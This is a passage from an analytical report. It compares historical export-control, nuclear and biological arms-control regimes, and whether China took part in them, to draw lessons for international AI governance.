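2. **Do outsiders adopt the rule later?** If they do, as when the outsider's risk falls to 2%, a strict coalition can protect people well beyond its members.
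3. **Does the producer's presence weaken the rule?** The example assumes that admitting the outsider leaves the insider with a risk of 2.5% instead of 1%. If the outsider would have accepted the strict rule, both could have reached 1%, for a joint risk of 1.99%.
4. **Does China keep what it signs?** The common rule gives a joint risk of 4.94% if both producers comply, but 6.4% if the outsider signs and changes nothing.

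## Export-control regimes that left China outside

China has stood outside several export-control regimes, which offer decades of evidence on whether such rules can work without a major producer. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) tried from 1949 to 1994 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and China. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has restricted missile exports since 1987 but has never admitted China, which has sold missiles. The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom in 1996 and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, meaning civilian products with military uses. China is not a member, but it eventually became a major maker of goods on Wassenaar's lists.

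### The China list

CoCom grew out of private talks among the United States, Britain and France. By 1948 the United States was recruiting other West European governments, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress. Under this informal arrangement, members met in Paris to agree on lists of goods, and each government enforced the lists under its own law.

After the Korean War broke out in 1950, CoCom's members restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union, and in 1952 they set up a separate China Committee to run the stricter list. Officials called the gap between the two lists the China differential. The gap widened in 1954, when the members shortened the Soviet list without shortening the Chinese one to match.

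The extra restrictions were hard to defend because a machine that a British firm could legally sell to Moscow could travel on to Beijing. Western exporters lost sales because of the longer list, but China did not necessarily go without the goods. Time's *Cutting the List* reported a complaint among foreign businessmen that the embargo was making China more dependent on the Soviet Union. In a memorandum of June 1957, the CIA named Britain, Japan, France and West Germany as the main sources of pressure for change. Those four, along with Norway, Denmark and Portugal, objected in principle to treating China differently. The United States kept its own total embargo.

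Before members abandoned the list, they weakened it by requesting exceptions to ship embargoed items. Kalijarvi (1957), in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs (Kalijarvi)*, told the US secretary of state that exceptions for China had grown from $3 million in 1954 to $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956. The list itself was formally as strict as before because the United States had blocked every attempt to revise it.

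Japan wanted to free 111 items from the embargo. Britain hinted that it might act alone, although American officials doubted it would take such an "extreme step", according to the CIA's *Summary Report and Recommendations*. China had encouraged a group of British traders campaigning against the embargo. In spring 1957, *Letter From the British Ambassador (Caccia)* warned Washington that the British government had faced considerable criticism in the House of Commons over China trade.

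On 30 May 1957 the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told the Commons that Britain would in future use the same export-control lists for China as for the Soviet bloc. He said other countries seemed to have been waiting for Britain and that he expected most to follow (Hansard 1957). They did, and the differential between the lists ended that year. Even President Dwight Eisenhower admitted a week after Lloyd's statement that he saw little advantage in keeping it, according to the editors' notes to Macmillan's *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower* (1957).

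The China list failed because a supplier left it. The plan had never depended on China's consent, so China's absence from the China Committee did not affect whether the list could work. The collapse was also limited, since items that members embargoed for the Soviet bloc stayed embargoed for China. In 1969, members added a much narrower set of extra restrictions on 42 items to hinder Chinese nuclear testing.

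### Leaks among members

In 1980 the Soviet Union wanted Japanese machines that could mill submarine propellers quiet enough to avoid detection, but no CoCom member could legally sell them. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Toshiba Machine, a Toshiba subsidiary, wanted the $17 million contract and colluded with Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker. Kongsberg provided the computers and software, and one of Japan's largest trading houses brokered the deal, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*.

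The sale took years to be discovered, and accounts differ on how it happened. In one, an employee of a trading firm tried to blackmail his colleagues and then wrote to CoCom. In the other, the US defence department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change back to the sale.

Norwegian police also found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported. Kongsberg had sold most of the control units to companies elsewhere in Europe, which fitted them to their own machines and re-exported them. Two went to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*.

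A buyer needs only one willing seller, which makes denial fragile when there are many suppliers:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − chance that one supplier leaks)^number of suppliers

An export-control regime can leak even when its members mostly comply, but it leaks less when few countries make the item. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of CoCom's 17 eventual members independently had a 2% chance each year of letting a forbidden machine through. A buyer would then have a 29% chance of getting at least one in any given year and about a 97% chance over ten years. With only three suppliers, those chances would fall to about 6% and 45%.

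How much damage the leak did is unclear. American defence officials first said the Toshiba machines had made Soviet submarines harder to detect. Later US statements conflicted on whether the propellers had become quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The evidence on CoCom as a whole is also mixed. The SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse* (2026) reports a consensus that it made a meaningful contribution despite the Soviet military build-up, but the businessmen in Time's report thought it had not noticeably slowed Soviet industry.

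The members could at least repair the breach. Norway admitted violations in early 1987, and Japan followed after several months of what the CIA's *The Toshiba Case* called "foot-dragging". A court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc*, Japan's trade ministry banned the company from trading with the countries on CoCom's lists for a year, the harshest penalty it could impose, and the government then policed exports far more closely. A US government paper in the CIA's archive argued that helping Japan and Norway strengthen their controls worked better than mandatory trade sanctions. The United States could take that approach because both governments were allies that had already accepted the rule.

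### Buying restraint from a missile seller

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) restricts exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, along with their parts. Its members share a list of controlled items and exchange information, but they have signed no treaty. China was not a member. In 1988, a year after the regime began, China supplied Saudi Arabia with medium-range ballistic missiles, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2001). American, European and Japanese export limits could do little to prevent the sale, because China made the missiles itself.

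The United States tried to get China to follow the guidelines as a non-member. American law provided for sanctions on foreign companies that traded in restricted missile technology, and successive administrations offered to lift or waive the sanctions in return for promises from China.

| Date | What the United States did | What China did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1991 | Imposed sanctions over missile technology sent to Pakistan | |
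| 1992 | Lifted those sanctions | Promised to follow the original 1987 guidelines |
| August 1993 | Imposed sanctions over parts of M-11 missiles sent to Pakistan | Said it would reconsider its promise |
| October 1994 | Agreed to lift the 1993 sanctions | Promised to export no surface-to-surface missiles above the regime's limit |
| November 2000 | Waived sanctions for past transfers and resumed processing satellite-launch applications | Promised not to export restricted missile parts and technology |
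| September 2001 | Imposed sanctions on a Chinese company over parts sent to Pakistan | |

China was open about the bargain. The Indian news agency PTI reported that when the sanctions returned in 1993, Liu Huaqiu, a vice foreign minister, told the American ambassador that the 1992 promise had been "predicated on" their removal. Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, began his account of the next deal by saying that history had repeated itself.

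Each promise closed a gap left by the one before. In 1994 China accepted the idea of "inherent capability", according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*. A missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, so a seller could appear to stay within the limit by quoting the range with a heavy one. The 1994 terms covered any missile that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, whatever the seller advertised. The 2000 promise extended to components and technology, according to Scoblic's *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (2000).

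The 2000 deal drew immediate criticism. Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman, said the administration had traded away American law for a vague promise that China might not keep, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Skip Sanctions After China Arms Vow*. The administration had partly anticipated this criticism. Its statement, published by the Acronym Institute, said that the waiver did not cover future transfers and that the promise's value would depend on China's conduct.

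Less than a year later, the United States penalised China's Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for selling restricted missile parts to a state-owned company in Pakistan. The Arms Control Association called the sale a violation of the November promise. The Congressional Research Service (2002) found that the Bush administration had imposed sanctions on Chinese entities five times by September 2002. Those cases involved Iran as well as Pakistan, and chemical weapons and cruise missiles as well as ballistic missiles, so they don't amount to five breaches of the MTCR promise.

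A government's promise to other governments also does little to restrain its companies unless it turns the promise into law. China did this in 2002, when it published a list of missile-related and dual-use items that companies needed a licence to export. Until then, it was easier for Beijing to say it hadn't known what a company was doing, and for the company to say it had broken no published rule.

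China's adherence to the guidelines from outside the regime therefore partly worked. China went from selling whole missiles in 1988 to accepting limits on missiles, then on parts, and finally to licensing exports under its own law. The breaches that the United States punished in 1993 and 2001 involved parts. But sanctions reveal only the breaches that American intelligence detected and the president chose to punish, and parts are easier to hide than missiles. The incentives were also flawed because the United States rewarded each new promise by forgiving earlier sales, so China could keep selling until the next negotiation and still expect relief.

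Membership might have brought more information and regular contact, but China and the members never achieved it. According to a Congressional Research Service report (2002), the Clinton administration had encouraged China to join, while Congress wanted China to meet conditions first. China applied in 2004, but the members did not admit it. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, attributes the stalled application to members' worries about China's exports and to China's declining interest afterwards. The members had made good conduct a condition of entry, so China had one less reason to meet that condition once entry looked unlikely.

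### A regime with a hostile member

According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, CoCom's members wanted to remove the obstacles to Russia's high-technology trade after the Cold War. They replaced CoCom, which had been aimed at Moscow, with the Wassenaar Arrangement, which Russia joined. The arrangement began with 33 states and now has 42, including Ukraine. Its members agree on lists of goods by consensus, but each government decides for itself whether to license a sale. When a Chinese chipmaker ordered one of ASML's most advanced lithography machines in 2018, it was already on Wassenaar's list. The United States still had to lobby the Dutch government to withhold the licence, according to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026).

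Wassenaar members did not agree on whether China was a target. William Reinsch, then a senior US commerce official, told the Senate in 2000 that most advanced economies in the group saw China as "an important market, not a threat". It is also unclear whether China ever tried to join. SIPRI lists Wassenaar among China's stalled applications, but a diplomatic source in Vienna told the South China Morning Post that China had "never actually applied".

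Wassenaar's consensus rule gave each member a veto, which became a serious problem after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) cited reports that Russia had blocked important controls on emerging technologies. Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member, and creating one would require Russia's vote. Nearly a quarter of a century after his Senate testimony, Reinsch wrote with Altynay Junusova in CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* that adding a technology could take up to three years, since members held only one plenary meeting a year and all 42 had to agree.

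Governments bypassed the veto by adopting their own controls. France introduced controls on quantum computing and advanced chips in February 2024, and Britain and Canada followed by June. In September, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) introduced US controls on quantum, chip and 3D-printing technology. American exporters now need a licence to send the listed items to any country that has not adopted equivalent controls. Officials refuse licences for countries such as China and Russia by default. Eleven countries had adopted or announced similar controls by the time Junusova and Reinsch wrote.

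The exception gives friendly governments a reason to match American rules, much as the tariff exemption in Nordhaus's climate club gives countries a reason to join. It offers China no comparable way to qualify. According to an International Institute for Strategic Studies analysis, summarised in The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026), by 2026 the partners had built export-control systems for quantum technology that were largely the same but legally separate.

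The EU had a harder legal problem, because its common control list depends on what members have accepted in the international regimes. In May 2025 all 27 governments told the Commission that they had accepted further commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", although the group had not adopted them. The Commission then added the items to the EU list. In the memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), it blamed Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes made in the regimes in 2024.

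Russia has not blocked every change to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists. At the December 2025 meeting, members revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance, according to the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). None of the changes named in the statement concern chips or quantum computers. According to a British government notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), Britain planned to adopt the changes agreed in the regimes' 2025 reviews on 1 December 2026, along with separate updates on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing.

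The veto has therefore delayed the members and deprived them of a common legal basis, but they can still control their own exports. SIPRI points out that they discussed chips and quantum computers at Wassenaar before adopting national controls, so the meetings were useful even without a decision. The two-thirds majority in Downs's model would have helped, because 28 of the 42 members could then have added an item over Russia's objection. The United States has also held the group back. SIPRI reports that in March 2025 the US commerce department restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced contact with foreign governments.

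National controls also leave gaps. Junusova and Reinsch counted fewer than 40 countries willing to enforce strict controls and nearly 150 in a "grey zone" with weak oversight. A buyer who fails in one country can try another, as Soviet buyers did in CoCom's time.

### Denying a technology and restraining a seller

CoCom's members could deny China machine tools without its agreement, provided that Britain, Japan, Norway and every other country that made them cooperated. The MTCR's members did need China's cooperation, because the conduct they wanted to change included China's own missile sales. A regime therefore needs the cooperation of the countries that make the technology it wants to deny, or whose conduct it wants to restrain. Wassenaar's experience also suggests that a country targeted by a control should not have a veto over it, since that country has every reason to block it. Inviting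 China into a consensus body that planned to restrict sales to China would therefore be self-defeating.

By this distinction, the American rule on renting advanced chips through overseas data centres, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is denial and can go ahead without China. A rule requiring every developer to test models for dangerous abilities before release is restraint. If China is excluded from that rule, Chinese developers are free to ignore it, just as China was free under the MTCR to sell missiles to Saudi Arabia.

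Export controls can also become less effective over time, because a country that cannot buy a product has a reason to make it. RUSI, a British defence institute, argues that recent controls accelerated China's efforts to build its own supply chain for quantum computing, including the refrigerators that cool the machines. The Star describes exclusion from Wassenaar as a driving force behind China's pursuit of self-reliance in defence technology. It is difficult to say how much the controls sped up this work, since China wanted self-reliance anyway. But once China can export a product, the old suppliers can no longer keep it from third countries on their own. Wassenaar's criteria for controlling a product therefore include whether it is available elsewhere.

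These three regimes can't show how often exclusion fails, and because all three left China out, they can't show whether including it would have worked better. China might have behaved differently as a member from Russia, the hostile member at Wassenaar. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which China joined in the 2000s, is a fairer test of membership. China's missile policy changed at the same time as its economy, foreign relations and interest in launching American satellites, so nobody can isolate the effect of the MTCR. Even a well-run supplier regime may be a poor guide to controlling software, because a model's weights can be copied anywhere in minutes, while a milling machine has to cross a border.

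With drones, China is now in the position Japan and Norway were in during the 1980s, supplying parts that a military power wants. In November 2026 China imposed new export controls on components that Russia uses to build and operate Iranian-designed Shahed attack drones, and Ukraine welcomed the decision, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). It is not yet clear how strictly China will enforce the controls. China belongs to neither the MTCR nor Wassenaar, and Russia belongs to both.

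## Nuclear rules made with and without the nuclear powers

China stood outside all three of those export-control regimes, but in nuclear diplomacy it refused some rules, joined others late and helped write at least one. Four arrangements show what happened when different producers were missing.

| Arrangement | Main absentees at the start | What they did later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | France and China | Tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 |
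| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | France, China, India, Israel and Pakistan | France and China joined in 1992; the others have nuclear weapons and remain outside |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, begun after India's 1974 test | China | Joined in 2004 and went on supplying reactors to Pakistan |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | All nine nuclear-armed states | None has joined |

### A test ban without inspectors

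In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow to discuss a ban on nuclear tests. The Americans and British wanted to ban all tests, but Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, withdrew an earlier offer of two or three inspections and refused to allow any, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. The three governments therefore banned tests only in the air, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. Underground tests, which are easier to hide, stayed legal.

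China's absence was part of the treaty's appeal to Moscow. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, cabled on 18 July that Khrushchev could not get China to join, so he wanted as many other countries as possible to sign in order to isolate it. Harriman and Khrushchev hoped that France would join once the treaty was complete, but France never did.

China responded with a much more demanding proposal. On 31 July it called on every country to destroy its nuclear weapons, close its foreign military bases and stop all tests, including underground ones, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. On 16 October 1964, the day it exploded its first bomb, China called the test ban "a big fraud" that protected three countries' monopoly, and noted that the United States had carried out several dozen underground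 tests since signing (*Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China*, 1964). The complaint was partly fair, but including China in the Moscow talks would not have resolved it. China was then about a year from its first explosion, and waiting for its consent would probably have let the other three go on testing in the open air.

The three signatories did stop testing in the atmosphere. *Long-range transport of radiocaesium derived from global fallout and the Fukushima accident* counts 543 atmospheric tests by all countries between 1945 and 1980. France carried out 41 of them in Polynesia from 1966, according to *Radiological Impact of Atmospheric Nuclear Weapons Tests at Mururoa and Fangataufa Atolls*, and Atomic Archive's *China's Nuclear Tests* lists 23 above-ground tests by China. These tests by the two non-signatories, all after the treaty, make up about 12% of the total.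 China's tests up to 1980, including underground ones, had a known yield of about 23 megatons, compared with 440 megatons for all atmospheric tests.

These totals slightly overstate the treaty's effect, because the big testers had already paused once, in 1959, before setting off their most powerful explosions in 1961 and 1962. The treaty made the next pause a lasting one, but it did not slow the arms race, since underground testing increased afterwards, as EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* notes.

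Scientists have measured radioactive fallout near Tokyo for more than six decades. *Temporal variations of 90Sr and 137Cs in atmospheric depositions* reports that fallout began to decline after 1963, but the decline was slowed by France and China, which had not joined the treaty and were still testing. It sped up after China's last atmospheric explosion in October 1980. So the treaty delivered much, but not all, of its benefit without two of the nuclear powers.

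The treaty's influence on the two outsiders, France and China, is harder to judge. Both now keep to its terms, though neither has signed it. France faced calls for boycotts of its products, and Australia, New Zealand, Argentina and Brazil set up laboratories to monitor its fallout. Those governments had a stronger case once the larger powers had stopped testing in the atmosphere. But France continued its atmospheric tests for eleven years after the treaty and China for seventeen, and each stopped only when it could test underground instead. The norm may have affected when they switched, but it didn't make them give up anything they still needed.

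The signatories have kept to the norm, even in bad times. Weitz reports in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations* that Thomas DiNanno, an American official, told the Senate in March 2026 that any resumed US testing would be underground.

China took part throughout the 1990s negotiations on a ban on all nuclear tests. The Los Angeles Times' *China Detonates Nuclear Blast but Vows to Join Ban* reported in June 1996 that China had given up its long-held demand to keep "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which had been an obstacle to agreement. Before signing, China finished its own testing programme, with one test that month and one more later. It was the second country to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, after the United States. Neither country has ratified the treaty, and it has never entered into force, so it has less legal force than the narrower test ban that China rejected.

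### How China came to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides countries into two groups. Those that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons but promise to pursue disarmament. All others promise not to acquire any, accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and get access to civilian nuclear technology. The cut-off date put France and China among the five states allowed to keep weapons, although neither had asked for this.

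The Baruch Plan of 1946, an earlier American proposal, had offered the Soviet Union no such place. It would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body when only the United States had the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. This supports Salib and Goldstein's view that China will not accept a deal that keeps it in second place.

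China denounced the NPT for years, then gradually changed its mind. In a toast at a White House dinner in 1984, Premier Zhao Ziyang said that China did not engage in nuclear proliferation or help others develop nuclear weapons. The toast is widely regarded as a milestone, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Zhao Ziyang, 1921-2005* (2005). China joined the IAEA the same year. It wanted foreign reactors, and after the Tiananmen killings of 1989 it also wanted to end its diplomatic isolation. When France announced in 1991 that it would join the NPT, China faced being the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty. That August, China told Japan's prime minister that it would in principle join, and it did so in March 1992, five months before France.

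China did not have to give up any warheads to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A comparable AI rule would let the countries that already have frontier models keep them and forbid everyone else to build any. China might privately like such a rule, but supporting it would contradict China's claim that every state has an equal right to develop AI.

While China was outside the nuclear rules, it reportedly helped Pakistan build a bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, wrote that China had supplied a weapon design and 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in the early 1980s, according to accounts the Washington Post published in 2009. China has denied helping. Physics Today's *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* makes the broader claim that spreading nuclear technology to the developing world became Chinese state policy around 1980.

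If Khan was right, China did more damage to the treaty while outside it than most members could have done. Joining did not stop the trade at once. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan magnets for enrichment centrifuges, a much less serious transfer than a bomb design. In 1996 China promised not to assist nuclear plants that inspectors could not visit.

### Does the treaty deserve the credit?

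The NPT has 191 members (United Nations, 2026). Only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* Supporters attribute this partly to the information inspectors gather, which makes cheating riskier, and partly to domestic politics.

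The record could look just as good if the treaty did nothing, because countries that don't want a bomb are the most willing to promise not to build one. Suppose that 90 countries each have a 1% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons and 10 have a 50% chance, whether or not they sign. If all of the 90 join, along with two of the 10, about 2% of members will pursue a bomb, compared with 50% of outsiders. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly attribute this difference to the treaty.

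The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They estimated how inclined each country was to accept such commitments from its wider record of joining treaties, and adjusted for that when comparing members with outsiders. In the invented example, this would mean comparing the two keen members with the eight keen outsiders. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that NPT members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

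Other researchers have been less sure. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that Fuhrmann and Lupu listed 13 quantitative studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship. Statistics may not be able to settle the question, because very few countries have ever sought the bomb, almost every country is now a member of the treaty, and a country's general willingness to sign treaties is an imperfect guide to how much it wants a nuclear weapon. On balance, Fuhrmann and Lupu's result is some, though not strong, evidence that the treaty helped.

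The treaty's record also bears on only part of the question about China. If the treaty succeeded, it did so by discouraging new producers. It is much weaker evidence that rules can restrain countries that already had the weapons, and whatever success it had in its first two decades came without two of those countries as members.

### Suppliers who were also rivals

India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan then began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. These seven suppliers included Cold War rivals, and France was still outside the NPT. The group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

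CoCom, which had several of the same members as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, restricted exports to the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union sold nuclear technology, so any buyer the United States refused could turn to it. Buyers could also turn to France, which had agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium but backed out in 1978, mainly under American pressure. A shared standard made it less likely that one member would accept an order another had refused. The group is the best nuclear precedent for inviting rivals to help write a rule, because it needed these suppliers to take part and they all had reason to fear new nuclear powers.

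China's NSG membership went less smoothly. Since 1992, NSG guidelines have barred members from selling reactors to a country unless the IAEA can inspect all its nuclear activities or the group agrees to an exception. Pakistan does not qualify. According to The Washington Times (2010), China had contracted in 1991 to build a reactor at Chashma in Pakistan. When it joined the NSG in 2004, it cited an earlier agreement that committed it to build a second. Other members accepted both reactors, but the Carnegie Endowment (2011) wrote that China had otherwise agreed under the guidelines not to export reactors to Pakistan.

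Then China planned two more reactors at the same site. It argued that its earlier agreements with Pakistan covered them, but a report quoted in the Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms* said that members widely understood the exception to apply only to the first two. The Express Tribune's *Atomic body should address China-Pakistan deal* (2010) reports that an American official, Thomas D'Agostino, suggested in September 2010 that the NSG should address the plan, a day after China indicated that it might not need the group's approval. The guidelines are voluntary, so nobody could force China to seek approval. A senior Chinese official later reportedly confirmed that China was involved in as many as six nuclear power projects in Pakistan, according to IDSA, an Indian defence institute.

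The United States had weakened its own position. In 2008 it persuaded the group to exempt India, which had also tested nuclear weapons outside the NPT. China accepted this but told members that it favoured "non-discrimination". By 2010 China was preparing nuclear exports to Pakistan without the group's permission, while the United States, Russia and France were preparing exports to India with it.

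Membership also gave China a veto, because the NSG, like Wassenaar, makes decisions by consensus. China has opposed India's admission on the ground that India has not signed the NPT, an argument that was at least based on the group's own criteria.

Still, the Chashma sales differ from the transfer of a bomb design because IAEA inspectors can visit the reactors, and the agency's board approved the arrangements for the third and fourth. China moved from allegedly supplying weapons material in the 1980s to disputing the terms on which it could sell inspected power stations. That change began before China joined the NSG, with Zhao's toast and its accession to the NPT, so most of it can't be credited to the group. But as a member, China had to defend the sales under the group's rules, which it would not have had to do as an outsider.

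### A ban without any nuclear-armed state

In July 2017, 122 countries adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans its members from possessing the weapons. No nuclear-armed state took part. Supporters argue that a legal ban will stigmatise nuclear weapons, as earlier bans did landmines, until governments are embarrassed to own them and companies are reluctant to help make them.

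The members of the nuclear ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reported that they adopted a declaration attacking the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence. They also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but left its long-term funding unresolved, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). These countries can help victims without the nuclear powers if they can find the money.

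The stigma has had no visible effect on nuclear arsenals. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, down from almost 15,000 in early 2017. But the total fell mostly because the United States and Russia dismantled retired warheads. The number of warheads in military stockpiles and available for use rose by roughly 130 in the year to January 2026, to about 9,745. China had around 620 warheads, more than twice its 2017 total, and was expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

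Supporters could reply that stigma takes generations, or that arsenals would have grown faster without the ban, and neither claim is easy to disprove. But the theory requires the treaty to change a nuclear-armed government's behavior at some point, and after nine years it is hard to name a government whose behavior has changed because of it. Effectiveness was defined earlier as a product, and the treaty scores zero because it covers none of the warheads, even though it demands almost everything.

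The NPT has the opposite problem, because the nuclear powers take part in its negotiations and can weaken the text. At its own review conference in New York that spring, diplomats from 130 states argued for four weeks and failed to agree on a final document, the third failure in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the breakdown mainly to a dispute between the United States and Iran. The five recognised nuclear powers were also quarrelling. The United States accused China of a prohibited test in 2020, and China dismissed an American proposal for arms talks as an attempt to shift responsibility. The five still cooperated to cut specific disarmament commitments from the draft.

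### Where AI differs

Like many works, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws on nuclear history. It justifies this partly by saying that AI researchers already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence. Shared intuitions make an argument easier to follow, but they don't make the two technologies alike.

Frontier AI is about as concentrated in a few countries as nuclear weapons were in 1963, when three governments could stop most nuclear testing. This similarity ends when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model, copy it and give it away. Pakistan could run the reactors it bought from China, but it could not copy them and give them away.

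Nuclear inspectors also have a material they can measure. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and its inspectors can weigh the material and seal the containers. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, since they are physical objects and few companies make them. Hatz reports the main objections to the comparison, which are that chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect than uranium, and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Baker is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He thinks inspectors could reduce the difficulty of verification to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before, if they concentrate on hardware and governments prepare the methods early. But he also thinks states would be less willing to accept costly inspections for AI, at least while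 they give its dangers a low priority.

The 1963 test-ban negotiators avoided the problem of verification by banning only explosions they could detect from abroad. Negotiators of an AI treaty don't have such an easy option, because satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are doing.

Governments owned the nuclear weapons, so a treaty signature committed the people who controlled them. Private companies build nearly all frontier AI models, so a government that signs an AI agreement still has to make those companies comply. State ownership doesn't guarantee compliance, since a Chinese state company sold centrifuge magnets to Pakistan, but it makes it harder for a government to claim it didn't know what a company was doing.

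Governments had seen Hiroshima before they negotiated any of these nuclear rules. According to several of the works Hatz reviews, governments have no comparable shared view of what AI could do.

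## Biological weapons and laboratory safety rules

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), then broke it on a larger scale than any other country is known to have. The treaty opened for signature in 1972 and bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. American and Soviet diplomats submitted identical drafts in 1971. Soon after signing, the Soviet government expanded a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Many worked at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines.

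### Why nobody could prove it

The convention allows work on dangerous germs for peaceful and protective purposes. A vaccine factory and a weapons plant can use the same tanks and the same bacteria, so analysts can't tell them apart in satellite photographs. The test-ban negotiators of 1963 could limit their treaty to explosions detectable from abroad, but growing bacteria in a tank produces no comparable signal. The convention has no inspectors either. A government that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

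In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. The American government suspected a leak from a military laboratory. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. Firm evidence from inside the Soviet biological weapons programme came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the work was offensive, though their hosts still denied it. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the programme in 1992. A team led by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, then found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound on the day of the leak.

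The Soviet Union, a major producer of biological weapons, signed the convention but almost entirely failed to comply with it. The cheating harmed the United States less than one might expect, because President Richard Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. Most other countries also avoided such weapons. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the convention a major part of the credit for this, although many of those countries may never have wanted the weapons.

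China joined in 1984. The US State Department alleges that China kept an offensive programme until at least the late 1980s, which would mean it too broke the treaty while a member. China says it has never had one. Without inspections, outsiders can do little to settle the matter.

### Five days left in Geneva

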